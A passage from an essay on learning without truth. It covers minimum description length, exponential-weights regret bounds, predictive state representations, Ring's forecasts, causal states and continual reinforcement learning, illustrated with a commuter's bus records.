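In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed that a learner should choose the summary that gives the shortest description of its data, including the bits needed to state the summary itself. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Peter Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data lets us describe the data in fewer symbols, so the more we can compress the data, the more we have learned about them. A very short program can print 10,000 digits that repeat the pattern 0001, but 10,000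 tosses of a fair coin almost never have a description much shorter than the list of results.

MDL counts the length of the summary because otherwise a "summary" that lists every morning would always score best. It measures Wang's conflicting requirements, correctness and compactness, both in bits, so a learner can work out how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies.

### What the summary costs

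The friend doesn't know in advance that the proportion will be 90 per cent. The commuter could begin by sending the number of ones, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities, but another method uses fewer bits.

For example, a notebook of two mornings has four possible records: 11, 10, 01 and 00. If we choose the best-fitting proportion for each record after seeing it, they get probabilities of 1, ¼, ¼ and 1. These add up to 2.5, but the probabilities behind a code can't add up to more than 1, so no code can match them all. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which do correspond to a code. With this code, every record takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, more bits than it would if the friend had known the best proportion beforehand.

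For 1,000 mornings the sum is about 40 instead of 2.5, so the extra length is log₂ 40, or about 5 bits. The commuter can send her record in about 474 bits, 469 for the mornings and 5 for the proportion. Any other code has a larger extra length for at least one possible record. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, therefore call this code the most robust choice, and point out that its interpretation doesn't require the model to be true in any sense.

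She can use the same count of bits to decide when a more detailed summary is worth having. Suppose she records a separate proportion for each weekday, with 200 mornings each. Stating five proportions takes about 21 bits, compared with 5 for a single one. If the bus was late on 60 Fridays and on 10 of each other weekday, the detailed summary brings the total down to 426 bits, so she should use it. If the bus was late on 24 Fridays and on 19 of each other weekday, the total rises to 489 bits. She should then keep the single proportion, because describing the slightly worse Fridays takes more bits than it saves.

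A code also amounts to a series of forecasts. The bits that each morning costs are a penalty for giving a low probability to what then happened. Suppose that every morning she gives a punctual bus the probability

(punctual mornings so far + ½) / (mornings so far + 1).

Her penalties will again add up to about 474 bits, whatever order the mornings came in, and each forecast will have used only earlier mornings. Her forecasts match the expectations that NARS forms when *k* is 1. So, at least on data like these, Wang's program forecasts well by a standard defined without reference to truth.

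### Only models and data

Rissanen had philosophical reasons for leaving truth out. In a 1989 passage that Grünwald quotes, he rejects the "false assumption" that some distribution generated the data, and describes the task as learning "useful properties from the data". Statisticians often design a method to find the true distribution within some class. Rissanen thought this a fundamental mistake, because the class usually doesn't contain that distribution. Grünwald sums up the alternative as "there are only models and data", and makes the product claim when he says that we may regard individual hypotheses simply as summaries of regularities.

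On this view, what counts as noise depends on which models are considered. Suppose the commuter's 100 late mornings were every second Friday, which is one working day in ten. Someone who considers only a single proportion of late mornings needs 474 bits to describe the record and regards most of it as noise. Someone who also considers fortnightly patterns needs 3.3 bits to specify which of the ten days is the late one and another bit to specify that she is using such a pattern, and these determine the rest of the record. Grünwald notes that we can never rule out that some other model would compress apparently noisy data very well.

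### Who chooses the code?

The commuter's code was fixed in advance and saves 526 bits. That saving is not an accident of notation, because no code can shorten more than one record in 2^*k* by *k* bits or more. A different code could change the ranking. If she and her friend had agreed to let a single digit stand for exactly this record, she could have sent it in one bit, but they would have had to choose the record before the mornings happened.

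Grünwald argues that nothing is arbitrary when we compare a finite number of models and the sum that was 40 for the commuter is finite for each of them. The sum can be infinite, for example if she wants to estimate an average arrival time and sets no limits on what it could be. She then has to favour some values over others. Grünwald and Roos call such a preference a luckiness function, because it determines which data the learner will be lucky with and do well on early. They accept that the choice is often partly subjective.

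Using every computer program as a possible description would avoid much of this, but no procedure can find the shortest program for every record. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* considers a learner that keeps finding shorter descriptions, each consisting of a model and the data encoded using that model. The fit may get worse along the way, and even though a best summary can exist, the learner may never be able to tell whether it has found it.

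The choice of models matters more than the choice of code. MDL won't find fortnightly patterns if nobody thinks to include them in the models. Grünwald also finds it "a bit ironic" that MDL can work badly when no model in the class is close to what produces the data, since Rissanen designed it not to depend on having a true model in the class. Grünwald and his colleague Langford constructed classification problems in which MDL keeps choosing an overly complex model that predicts poorly, however much data it receives. So even if a method can be interpreted without assuming a true model, it may not work well without one.

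### Sixteen forecasters

Prediction with expert advice begins with the rivals. Suppose that every morning 16 forecasters each tell the commuter how likely the bus is to be late. They might include a neighbour, a phone app and a rule such as "late when it rains". A forecaster who says 0.3 loses 0.3 if the bus is on time and 0.7 if it is late. The commuter makes her own forecast from theirs and is scored in the same way. Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster who turns out to have done best. (The commuter's 5 extra bits were also a regret, measured against the best proportion.)

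She can keep her regret low with a rule called exponential weights. At the start, she gives every forecaster a weight of 1. Each morning her forecast is the average of the 16 forecasts, weighted by these numbers. When she has seen whether the bus was late, she updates each forecaster's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−*η* × loss).

The learning rate *η* determines how sharply the learner reacts to losses. With *η* = 0.149, a forecaster who loses 0.9 keeps 87 per cent of his weight that morning, and one who loses 0.2 keeps 97 per cent. A forecaster whose total loss is 20 greater than the leader's has about a twentieth of the leader's weight. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) describes a version in which the learner follows one forecaster, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight, instead of averaging.

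The proof that this works follows the total weight. It starts at *N*, the number of forecasters. A standard inequality shows that if the commuter loses *ℓ* on some morning, the total shrinks that morning at least by the factor exp(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8). If her total loss after *T* mornings is *L*, the total weight is therefore at most

*N* × exp(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8).

It must also be at least as large as the best forecaster's own weight, which is exp(−*ηL**), where *L** is that forecaster's total loss. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

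*L* − *L** ≤ ln *N* / *η* + *ηT* / 8.

*Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives this bound in a more general form. The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and it then equals

√(*T* ln *N* / 2).

For 16 forecasters and 1,000 mornings, *η* is 0.149 and the bound is about 37. The simpler proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a bound twice as high, about 74. According to the book, a tighter analysis matches the known lower bound, so little room remains for a better rule.

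Solomonoff's proof used the weight that the learner gives to the true process. This proof uses the weight given to the best forecaster instead, so it doesn't refer to a true process. The guarantee holds "irrespective of the values of the signal and the experts' predictions" (*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, 2017). Even if the company changes its routes every week, or a malicious dispatcher reads the commuter's forecast before deciding when the bus leaves, she will do at most 0.037 worse per morning than the best of the 16 forecasters over 1,000 mornings, and at most 0.004 worse over 100,000, provided *η* is chosen to suit the number of mornings.

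*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls this low regret "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning", but stresses that the learner must see the losses of all the experts after each round. The commuter can score every forecaster once she knows whether the bus was late. She couldn't if the forecasters recommended different routes to work and she saw only how long her own took. The bound also compares losses on the events that happened. If following another forecaster would have changed those events, low regret doesn't show that she was right not to follow him.

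### The best of a bad lot

Doing nearly as well as the best forecaster is of little use if all the forecasters are bad. This can happen to the Bayesian who believed that a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. If we score forecasts in bits, as MDL does, and set *η* to 1 (using natural logarithms), exponential weights becomes Bayes' theorem, and the regret is never more than log₂ *N* bits. She has two hypotheses, so her regret can never exceed one bit. But if she tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and gets 5,000 heads, she will do almost perfectly by the standard of regret and still lose about 1,258 bits more than someone who knows nothing about the coin and says "50 per cent" every time.

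The bound grows slowly as forecasters are added. With a million instead of 16, the bound for 1,000 mornings rises only from 37 to 83. The added forecasters can be combinations of the original ones. Suppose one forecaster is excellent until the route changes and another is excellent afterwards. Neither has a good total over all the mornings, so the commuter should compare herself with someone who switches between them. There are about 240,000 ways to follow one of the 16 and switch at most once in 1,000 mornings. If she treats each of these as a forecaster, the bound is about 79. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* likewise reduces complicated strategies to a weighted collection of experts.

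This lets a learner cope with change without settling on any one forecaster. But somebody still has to propose the forecasters, and if all 16 ignore roadworks, so will every combination of them.

The theory can also replace part of what the realist wanted from truth, which is a way to compare learners. Two commuters with different notebooks can both forecast the same 100 new mornings and compare their losses to see who forecast those mornings better. Comparing how far each has compressed her own record wouldn't settle who understands the bus better, since one may have had more predictable mornings. A realist will say that the shared test also leaves open who was right about the bus.

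### Will the pattern last?

The commuter's 474 bits apply only to the 1,000 mornings she has already recorded. If the company changes the route and half of all buses are late from then on, the 90 per cent summary will be worse than no summary, even though it was the best one for her past. Each new morning will take an average of 1.74 bits to record with it, compared with one bit to copy out.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a related complaint in an online review of a book by Rissanen. He says we need a reason to think either that minimal models will also predict or explain well, or that prediction and explanation aren't worth doing. He thinks Rissanen takes the second view and defends it with "little more than bluster".

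MDL's supporters do have results about prediction, but these again depend on assumptions about the world. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, conclude that compression is almost always the best strategy for prediction. Their main condition is that the data are random relative to every hypothesis under consideration, which means roughly that no hypothesis leaves a further pattern to exploit. "On time 90 per cent of the time" would fail this condition if the late mornings were every second Friday. Grünwald limits his claims about future data to data "coming from the same source", and he says that they become provable if one of the distributions in the class generates the data, which is the realizability assumption again. He also wants MDL to find the true distribution in the ideal case where there is one, although he treats this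 only as a sanity check.

The regret bound does cover the future without such an assumption. Before the first morning, the commuter can be sure that she will finish within 37 of the best forecaster. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the best forecaster will be accurate, or that the forecaster leading after 500 mornings will predict well on the 501st.

Realists are therefore right that anyone who expects a summary to go on working relies on a regularity that will continue whether or not she has written it down. Neither theory can supply that regularity. Rissanen's followers can answer that she need only hope for it. Grünwald and Roos make a similar distinction when they say that a learner may favour a simple model because it would be useful, without believing that it is likely to be true. But if her hope is fulfilled, it will be because the buses kept running to the same pattern.

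She still has to concede much less than a correct description. Her forecasts will keep working only if the proportion of punctual buses stays near 90 per cent, and she can rely on that without any opinion about when the driver leaves the depot or whether he stops for coffee.

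## How much knowledge can be written as predictions of experience?

People also seem to know things that aren't predictions, such as when a bus driver leaves the depot, or that a cup is still in the cupboard after the door closes. Some AI researchers have tried to rewrite such knowledge as predictions of what a learner would see or feel if it acted in a certain way. For example, Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, takes "my keys are in my pocket" to mean that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel my keys. If we can rewrite all knowledge like this, a learner could know about cupboards and depots while describing only its own inputs and actions, which would strongly support the product claim.

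### Reaching for something out of sight

Gary Drescher wrote an early program of this kind and described it in *Made-Up Minds* (1991). He wanted to reproduce the first stages of Piaget's account of infancy in a simulated agent with a hand and an eye. The agent stores what it learns as schemas. Like Piaget's schemes, each schema has a context, an action and a result. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) gives an example: if the agent sees its hand at one position and moves the hand backward, it will see the hand at another.

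The program finds its schemas by comparing how often a result follows an action with how often it occurs without the action. Suppose the agent touches something 10 per cent of the time after it reaches forward, but only 2 per cent of the time otherwise. The program then creates a schema in which reaching leads to touching, and looks for contexts that make the schema more reliable. If reaching nearly always leads to touching when the agent sees an object ahead, the program adds a second schema with that sight as its context. It can also reach a goal in several steps by chaining schemas, using the result of one as the context of the next.

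This method fails when the eye turns away. The object may still be within reach, but the agent now senses the same thing as it would if there were nothing to touch. Objects tend to stay where they are, however, so if reaching forward worked a moment ago, it will probably work again. When the program detects a schema that is unreliable overall but tends to keep working once it has worked, it creates what Drescher called a synthetic item, which stands for whatever unknown condition makes the action succeed. The program switches the item on after a successful reach, and off after a failed one or after enough time that the object has usually gone.

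Other schemas can then use the synthetic item as if it were an input. The agent can learn that seeing an object ahead switches the item on, and the item stays on when the agent looks away. An observer would say the agent believes the object is still there. Ring credits Drescher's agent with a rudimentary understanding of object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when nobody perceives them.

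The synthetic item is an impressive result for constructivism, because the program gets something like a persisting object from a prediction about touch. A realist will point out that this works only in a world where objects persist. If things vanished at random whenever the eye turned away, a reach that had just worked would be no more likely to work again, and nothing would lead the program to create the item. But the program depends only on the regularity in touch, so it would create the same item if something other than a persisting object produced the same pattern.

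Later researchers have used the same structure of context, action and result. Johnston describes a 2007 system by Perotto and colleagues that also adds synthetic elements for hidden properties. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, uses "constructivist AI" in a more ambitious sense, arguing that people cannot design a large intelligent system part by part, so the system has to build and reorganise much of its own architecture as it learns. Drescher's agent, by contrast, invents new items for its schemas but does not change the mechanism that invents them.

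### Four tests in the dark

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh gave a mathematical form to the idea of replacing hidden things with predictions. The usual way to deal with something an agent can't sense is to list the hidden states the environment might be in and give each a probability. Littman and his colleagues gave probabilities to tests instead. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions.

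Suppose a robot stands in the dark with a wall on one of its four sides. It can turn 90 degrees to the right, or extend a finger to feel whether the wall is in front of it. The table gives the probability that it will feel the wall in each of four tests.

| What has happened so far | Extend finger | Turn once, then extend | Turn twice, then extend | Turn three times, then extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
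| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Extended finger, felt nothing | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Then turned, extended finger, felt nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then turned again, extended finger, felt nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot needs to store only the current row, not how often it has turned, because the row contains everything about the past that matters for the future. To update its prediction for a test after an observation, the robot divides the probability that the observation occurs and the test then succeeds by the probability that the observation occurs. At the start, for example, the chance of feeling nothing in front is 0.75, and the chance of feeling nothing and then finding the wall after one turn is 0.25. So once the robot has felt nothing, the second test has a probability of 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33.

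Littman and his colleagues proved that if a model with *n* hidden states can describe an environment, an agent needs the probabilities of at most *n* tests to predict everything that the model predicts. The wall may be in front of the robot, to its right, behind it or to its left, so there are four hidden states, and four tests are enough. The two methods use the same numbers in this example, since the chance of feeling the wall after one turn is the chance that the wall is on the right.

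The hidden-state model and the predictive model differ when some hidden states make no difference to any test. If the wall might be brick or wood, and the robot's finger can't tell them apart, the hidden-state model needs eight states but the predictive model still needs only four tests. An agent that stores predictions therefore loses only the distinctions that its experience could never reveal. This supports the product claim, though a realist will add that the wall is still either brick or wood.

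### From a fingertip to a doorway

Each test specifies an exact sequence of steps, but we usually care much less about timing. Ring gives the example of whether a door will open if I turn the handle, where it hardly matters at which moment it opens. He prefers general value functions, which he calls forecasts. A forecast specifies a way of behaving, the conditions for starting and stopping, and a quantity to predict. Its value is the expected total

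*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ,

where the *c*'s are amounts that the agent collects at each step, *z* is an amount that it receives at the end, and *k* is the step at which the behaviour stops.

For example, a robot forecasts its distance from a wall by predicting the total it would count if it walked forward to the wall. Each step counts as 1 and the ending counts as 0, so the total is the number of steps. To forecast whether extending its finger would touch something, it counts nothing along the way and 1 at the end if the finger makes contact.

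The robot can learn such forecasts without anyone telling it the right answers. Suppose it expects to reach the wall in seven steps. It takes one step, gets a better view, and now expects to need five more. That makes six in total, so it moves its earlier estimate from seven towards six. Ring cites a system called Horde, which learned thousands of forecasts at once, including forecasts about behaviours it wasn't following.

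Because one forecast can predict the value of another, forecasts can build up in layers. Ring works through twelve layers in a thought experiment about a robot with wheels, a camera with a narrow field of view and a finger with a touch sensor. The robot can roll forward or backward, rotate by 30 degrees, or extend its finger. The camera's pixels arrive in scrambled order, and the robot isn't told that they have to do with vision.

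The first forecast is whether the robot would touch something if it extended its finger now. The next ones are what that forecast would be after one rotation to the left or right, and further rotations give a ring of twelve forecasts. The robot then learns to rotate until it can touch something, and a forecast that this would succeed roughly means that something is next to the robot. Distance is the number of steps forward until something is next to it. A wall is something that the robot can roll along while keeping a touchable surface at its side, and a room is a place with walls not far away in four directions. In a doorway, the robot would soon touch something if it turned left or right, but would reach a room if it rolled forward. All these forecasts are ultimately about a single sensor that reads either 0 or 1.

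Ring also describes a round obstacle that disappears while the robot's camera points elsewhere. The robot keeps forecasting that it would reach something if it turned and rolled that way, and corrects the forecast only when it looks and sees empty floor. The forecast was already wrong before the robot looked, because it would have touched nothing there. Ring's definitions allow for this because each forecast has an ideal value that depends on the actual state of the environment, and the robot's estimate only approximates that value.

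Wang's standard doesn't allow for an error of this kind, because he judges a belief against past evidence. So even if we can write all of a learner's knowledge as forecasts, the knowledge needn't be just a summary of the learner's experience, because forecasts are about possible experience, and what experience is possible depends on what is on the other side of the room.

Ring resists talk of an objective world. He stresses that his robot never assumes there are walls, and that its forecast of a distance is private, because a robot with different wheels would need a different number of steps. Suppose one robot forecasts 12 steps to a wall and another, with wheels half the size, forecasts 24. Both can be right, but if the second robot's number is double the first's for every wall in the building, the obvious explanation is that their forecasts are about the same walls.

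Ring chose every forecast by hand, and he says that how an agent could decide for itself which forecasts are worth learning is an open question. He also assumed that the robot had enough experience and could find any regularity connecting its inputs to the values it had to predict. His thought experiment therefore makes a good case that forecasts can express knowledge of rooms and doorways, but it doesn't show that a machine would acquire that knowledge.

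He hypothesises that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own inputs and actions, but he doesn't know whether predictions can express everything an agent needs to know. One of his examples shows how difficult this may be. Visitors to the website of Cyc, a very large database of facts entered by people, were once asked to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows, and that bauxite ore is a natural resource of Greece. The first fact is easy to express as a prediction of what lifting a cane and a pillow would feel like. For the second, I might predict that I would find the same claim in a geology book, but the book could be wrong. I could instead predict what I would find if I dug in the right part of Greece, but this uses "Greece" and "bauxite", which also need translating into predictions. Facts that have left no traces, such as the bus driver's yawns in 1974, are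 even harder to translate.

### A warning that comes too late

An agent that can make any number of predictions needs a way to choose which to keep. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue in *What's a good prediction?* that choosing them by accuracy can leave the agent with useless ones.

Suppose a robot predicts at every step whether it will be touching a wall at the next step. In 1,000 steps it touches a wall on ten separate occasions, for several steps each time. A predictor that always says "the same as now" will be wrong only at the beginning and end of each contact, or 20 times in all. A second one predicts every contact but also gives 30 false alarms. The first makes fewer errors but never predicts a collision in advance.

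Kearney and colleagues began with a similar case, in which an estimate that merely follows an on-off signal has a lower total error than one that rises before the signal does. They then studied the problem in the computer game Minecraft, using a simplified version of Ring's robot in a square pen. The agent received a touch signal and 100 randomly chosen pixels from its view. It learned to predict whether it could touch something in front of it, and used this prediction to learn two more about what it could touch after turning left or right.

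One version of the agent based its first prediction on the pixels. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could only raise its estimate while it was touching a wall and lower it afterwards. Over 250,000 steps, the second version accumulated less error on the researchers' measure, but the further predictions built on its first one were very poor. For instance, as the agent turned away from a wall, it predicted a wall on its left where there was none. The error scores of these further predictions barely revealed the problem, because they differed only slightly between the two versions.

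This is a fair warning about error scores, but it doesn't quite show that an accurate prediction can be useless. The measure estimates how far a prediction is from the best prediction its inputs allow, so a prediction with almost no inputs can score well while being wrong about the wall. Kearney and colleagues could tell it was wrong because the pen was simple enough to compare the predictions with the walls' true positions. By that comparison, the more useful version was also more accurate.

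They admit that such a comparison is impossible in most interesting environments, and propose looking inside the learner instead. Their measure is high when a prediction relies heavily on inputs whose influence has stopped changing much, and it did separate the two versions. They tested it in one simple room against a rival they had designed to fail, so it may not work as well elsewhere. The measure also shows only whether the inputs matter to the prediction. An agent could learn to predict the colour of each wall from highly relevant pixels, but the prediction would be useless if the agent's only goal was to avoid bumping into things. So Wang has a point when he insists that the value of a summary depends on the learner's goals.

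### The smallest complete summary

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group two histories together if each possible future is as probable after one as after the other, and they call each group a causal state. To predict everything about the future that its past allows, a learner needs to remember only which causal state its history belongs to. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) still uses this definition, to study rows of magnetic spins.

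Suppose the commuter's bus is never late two mornings in a row, and after a punctual morning it is late half the time. If she writes 1 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one, her notebook never contains consecutive zeros. She could have recorded infinitely many histories, but there are only two causal states, because once she knows the latest entry, the earlier ones don't help her predict the future.

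Late mornings follow half of the punctual ones, so there are half as many of them. The bus is therefore punctual on 2/3 of mornings and late on 1/3. To measure how much the commuter has to remember, Shalizi and Crutchfield use the average information in the current state, which in this case is

(2/3) × log₂(3/2) + (1/3) × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits.

The table compares this with other things she might remember. The last column gives her average uncertainty about the next morning, also in bits.

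| What she remembers | Memory | Uncertainty about the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Only that two buses in three are punctual | 0 | 0.918 |
| The latest morning | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| The last two mornings | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| The last five mornings | 3.585 | 0.667 |

Remembering the latest morning improves her forecasts, but remembering more uses memory without improving them further. Using minimum description length might produce a shorter summary with slightly worse forecasts, whereas using causal states loses no accuracy. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, discuss how the two approaches are connected.

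Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the only summary that predicts as well as possible with as little memory as possible. If another way of grouping histories predicts equally well, each of its groups must fit inside one causal state. A group that mixed late and punctual mornings, for example, would give both the same forecast, which would be worse on average than separate forecasts. A grouping that splits any causal state, as the commuter does when she remembers two mornings, uses more memory. So a grouping that predicts equally well with no more memory must be the same as the causal states, except perhaps for histories that have no chance of occurring.

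*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* adds that groups with full predictive power are enough to make the best possible forecasts under any reasonable way of scoring errors. Learners who score their errors differently can therefore all use the same groups.

The theorem implies that two ideal learners who want to predict the same process with as little memory as possible will arrive at the same states, whatever they believed at first. These learners have a reason to agree, whereas von Glasersfeld saw no particular reason for good learners to do so. The states also depend on the exact probabilities of the process, which no finite record of observations contains. The learners therefore agree on a fact about the process and not just a summary of what either of them has seen, which favours the realist.

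### What the agreement assumes

Shalizi and Crutchfield list the strong assumptions behind the theorem, including that the learner already knows the exact probability of every sequence, that the process is stationary, and that nothing outside the recorded series can help with prediction. Under the first assumption, learning is already over. Two commuters with a month of notes each may well group their mornings differently, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much longer they would have to wait before they agreed. If the company keeps changing the service, there may be no fixed set of states for them to agree on.

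The learner in the theorem also only watches, whereas Drescher's agent and Ring's robot act, and their choices partly determine what they sense. Two robots that explore the same house differently will record different series of observations and may need different states to predict them.

Learners with identical records agree only if they want to predict the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are optimal for this task, which they call "the hardest job". A learner who wants to predict only a few steps ahead may sometimes manage with fewer states, and a passenger who doesn't care which bus comes or when needs none. Different goals can therefore justify different summaries of the same process, as Wang would expect.

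Shalizi and Crutchfield call the states "causal" in the weakest sense they can, taken from David Hume, in which one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. States that are causal in this sense need not show how the process works. One commuter may think that mechanics repair the bus overnight whenever it has been late, and another that a late driver always gets the next day off and his replacement is never late. As with the coffee stop, both theories fit the same notebook, and here they also lead to the same two states, but at least one of the commuters is wrong about the bus company.

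They share something close to the structure that Worrall thought survives from one scientific theory to the next. It avoids Newman's objection that such a structure has almost no content, because each state is a definite group of records that the commuter could have made. But the structure therefore describes the records, and van Fraassen could accept all of it without believing in anything unobservable. *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper that applies causal states to physics, is subtitled "Subjective Observations and Objective Dynamics". The subtitle also fits the theorem, since the states follow from the process only after an observer has chosen what to record.

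Changing what the learner records can hide a large difference in the world. Suppose the commuter's neighbour works every second day and records the bus only on those mornings. After a punctual bus, the next one she records is late a quarter of the time, and after a late bus, half the time. Like the commuter, she has two causal states, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and needs 0.918 bits of memory. A very different daily service would give her records with exactly the same probabilities. In that service, the bus is late one morning in six after a punctual bus and two mornings in three after a late one, so late buses tend to come in runs.

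Two people who both worked every second day could therefore agree on everything the theorem covers, and predict their own mornings as well as anyone could, without knowing whether the bus is ever late two days in a row. They could find out by going to the stop on their days off.

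## Does a learner in a large world ever finish?

Someone who has worked out the causal states of a stationary bus service has nothing more to learn about forecasting it. Most learners, however, face a world far too big to work out completely. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning researchers from the University of Alberta, proposed the big world hypothesis (2024), which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes. It holds that in many decision-making problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They argue that, if so, the agent may do better to keep adjusting an approximation than to settle on a solution.

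The hypothesis concerns capacity, one part of what Wang calls insufficient knowledge and resources. According to *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), an Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute page about an earlier talk, an agent with such limited capacity could not represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, even with infinite data. Javed and Sutton expect this to stay true however powerful computers become. That is plausible, partly because each computer's environment includes all the others. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) likewise aims to build long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their inputs in a "vastly more complex world".

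*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an earlier and more abstract version of the argument. An agent that is part of its environment can't straightforwardly hold an exact model of that environment, because the model would have to include the whole agent. But a description can be correct without being an exact copy. For example, a creature in the Game of Life could know the four rules of its world without knowing which squares are on.

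### A hundred towns and one timetable

Suppose the commuter takes a job that sends her to a new town every 50 working days, picked at random from 100 towns. Each town has one bus, with a fixed departure time that no other town's bus shares. She can remember only one departure time. If she learns the time in one town and never replaces it, she will be right on about 1 per cent of mornings, but if she replaces it after her first morning in each new town, she will be right on about 98 per cent.

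She therefore does best if she never stops learning, even though nothing in her world changes. If she could remember 100 times, she could learn them all and stop. This is a better argument for the endpoint claim than one based on a changing world, because nobody can reply that there is a larger pattern behind the changes. But the list of 100 times is still a correct description that needs no revision, and a realist can say that the commuter keeps learning because she can remember only a hundredth of it at once.

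### Averaging and tracking

Researchers call this kind of continual adjustment tracking. A simple tracker moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation, for example a tenth:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (observation − old estimate).

A running average follows the same rule, but with a step that shrinks. The hundredth observation moves the average a hundredth of the way toward the new value, and the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way. Suppose a noiseless signal is 0 for 100 steps and 1 after that.

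| Steps since the change | Running average | Tracker with a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99997 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The tracker gets as far in 22 steps as the running average does in 900, but it does worse when the signal is noisy but its average stays the same. For example, a bus might come at 8:12 on average and typically vary by 3 minutes. After 1,000 mornings, the running average will typically be off by about 0.1 minutes, and its error will keep shrinking. The tracker will typically be off by 0.7 minutes however long it runs, because it is only about as accurate as a plain average of 19 mornings.

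A learner can therefore keep adapting for ever after it has stopped improving. The tracker's estimates stop getting better after the first couple of months, and all its learning from then on goes into keeping them up to date.

### When the best agents never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats whether an agent should keep tracking or settle as a property of the problem. Abel and colleagues specify an environment, a measure of performance, the set of agents a designer could build, and the set of simpler behaviours those agents switch among. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best agents ever settles on one of the simpler behaviours, so in such a problem none of the simpler behaviours is optimal.

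Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At every step, the layout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, and the agent can see its position but not which layout it is in. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each position. One version updated its estimates with a constant step size of 0.1, and the other reduced its step size towards zero. The version with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs, which the researchers call unsurprising.

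A better agent for this grid than either version would know all ten layouts and use what it bumped into to work out which one was current. It would never settle on one route, so it would count as a continual learner, but it would have nothing left to discover about the grid except the current layout. The definition doesn't distinguish between learning something new and recalling the right thing at the right time. If the commuter knows the school-term and holiday timetables by heart, few people would say that she learns something each time she switches between them.

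As with a single agent, the result depends on which simpler behaviours we start from. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, we can turn any continual reinforcement learning problem into an ordinary one by starting from a different set of behaviours. They reply that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice. For example, if the agent is a neural network, the simpler behaviours are whatever it can do with its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) fixed, and the network's size depends on what engineers can afford to build. This defence is reasonable, and it ties the definition to the big world hypothesis, because the best agents have to keep switching behaviours when no fixed setting of the weights in a network of that size stays good enough.

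Abel and colleagues state that it is undecidable whether an agent can stop, which means that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case, even with complete knowledge of the agent and its environment.

### Learning without a solution

Abel and colleagues argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field wrongly treats learning as a search for a solution. A program for backgammon or Go plays a vast number of games, becomes good enough, and stops learning. Researchers judge learning algorithms by whether they reach such a point, and often try to prove that they will. The paper would keep learning that ends as a special case and give more attention to agents that go on improving. It cites the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which explains that an agent can keep trying to get more reward without ever reaching the maximum.

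If there is no solution, it is harder to say how well an agent is doing. The paper raises but does not answer the questions of how to evaluate such agents, how to define this kind of learning, and whether regret and sample complexity (the number of examples a learner needs) still apply.

Regret still works fairly well as a measure in a changing world, as long as the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, because the agent can be compared with strategies that switch over time. Sample complexity works less well, because an agent that has become good enough may not stay good enough when the world changes.

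Hamidi and Deacon complain that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation, and they take a definition from evolution. In their account, adaptation combines a process that improves solutions to a known problem with one that produces variety without any objective, for instance when a species escapes competition by finding a new way to live. The second process needs only a minimal criterion for survival and doesn't rank the survivors, much like von Glasersfeld's idea of viability. Evolution has produced many ways to fly, and we have no reason to expect them to converge on a single best wing design.

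This explains why a population of learners might never converge, but not why any one of them should keep learning. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon, who said that organisms "satisfice", or do well enough, instead of optimising. A commuter who already catches her bus reliably enough has a good reason to stop learning.

Something therefore has to keep raising the standard. Hamidi and Deacon point to coevolution, in which organisms change the environment to which they and others must adapt. They say they haven't shown how an evolutionary process of this kind would get started in a brain. But a learner whose opponents also learn can still have a final strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random, with equal chances, will break even on average against any opponent, even one who keeps learning. She has to keep learning only if she also wants to take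 advantage of opponents who play predictably.

### An agent made of its world

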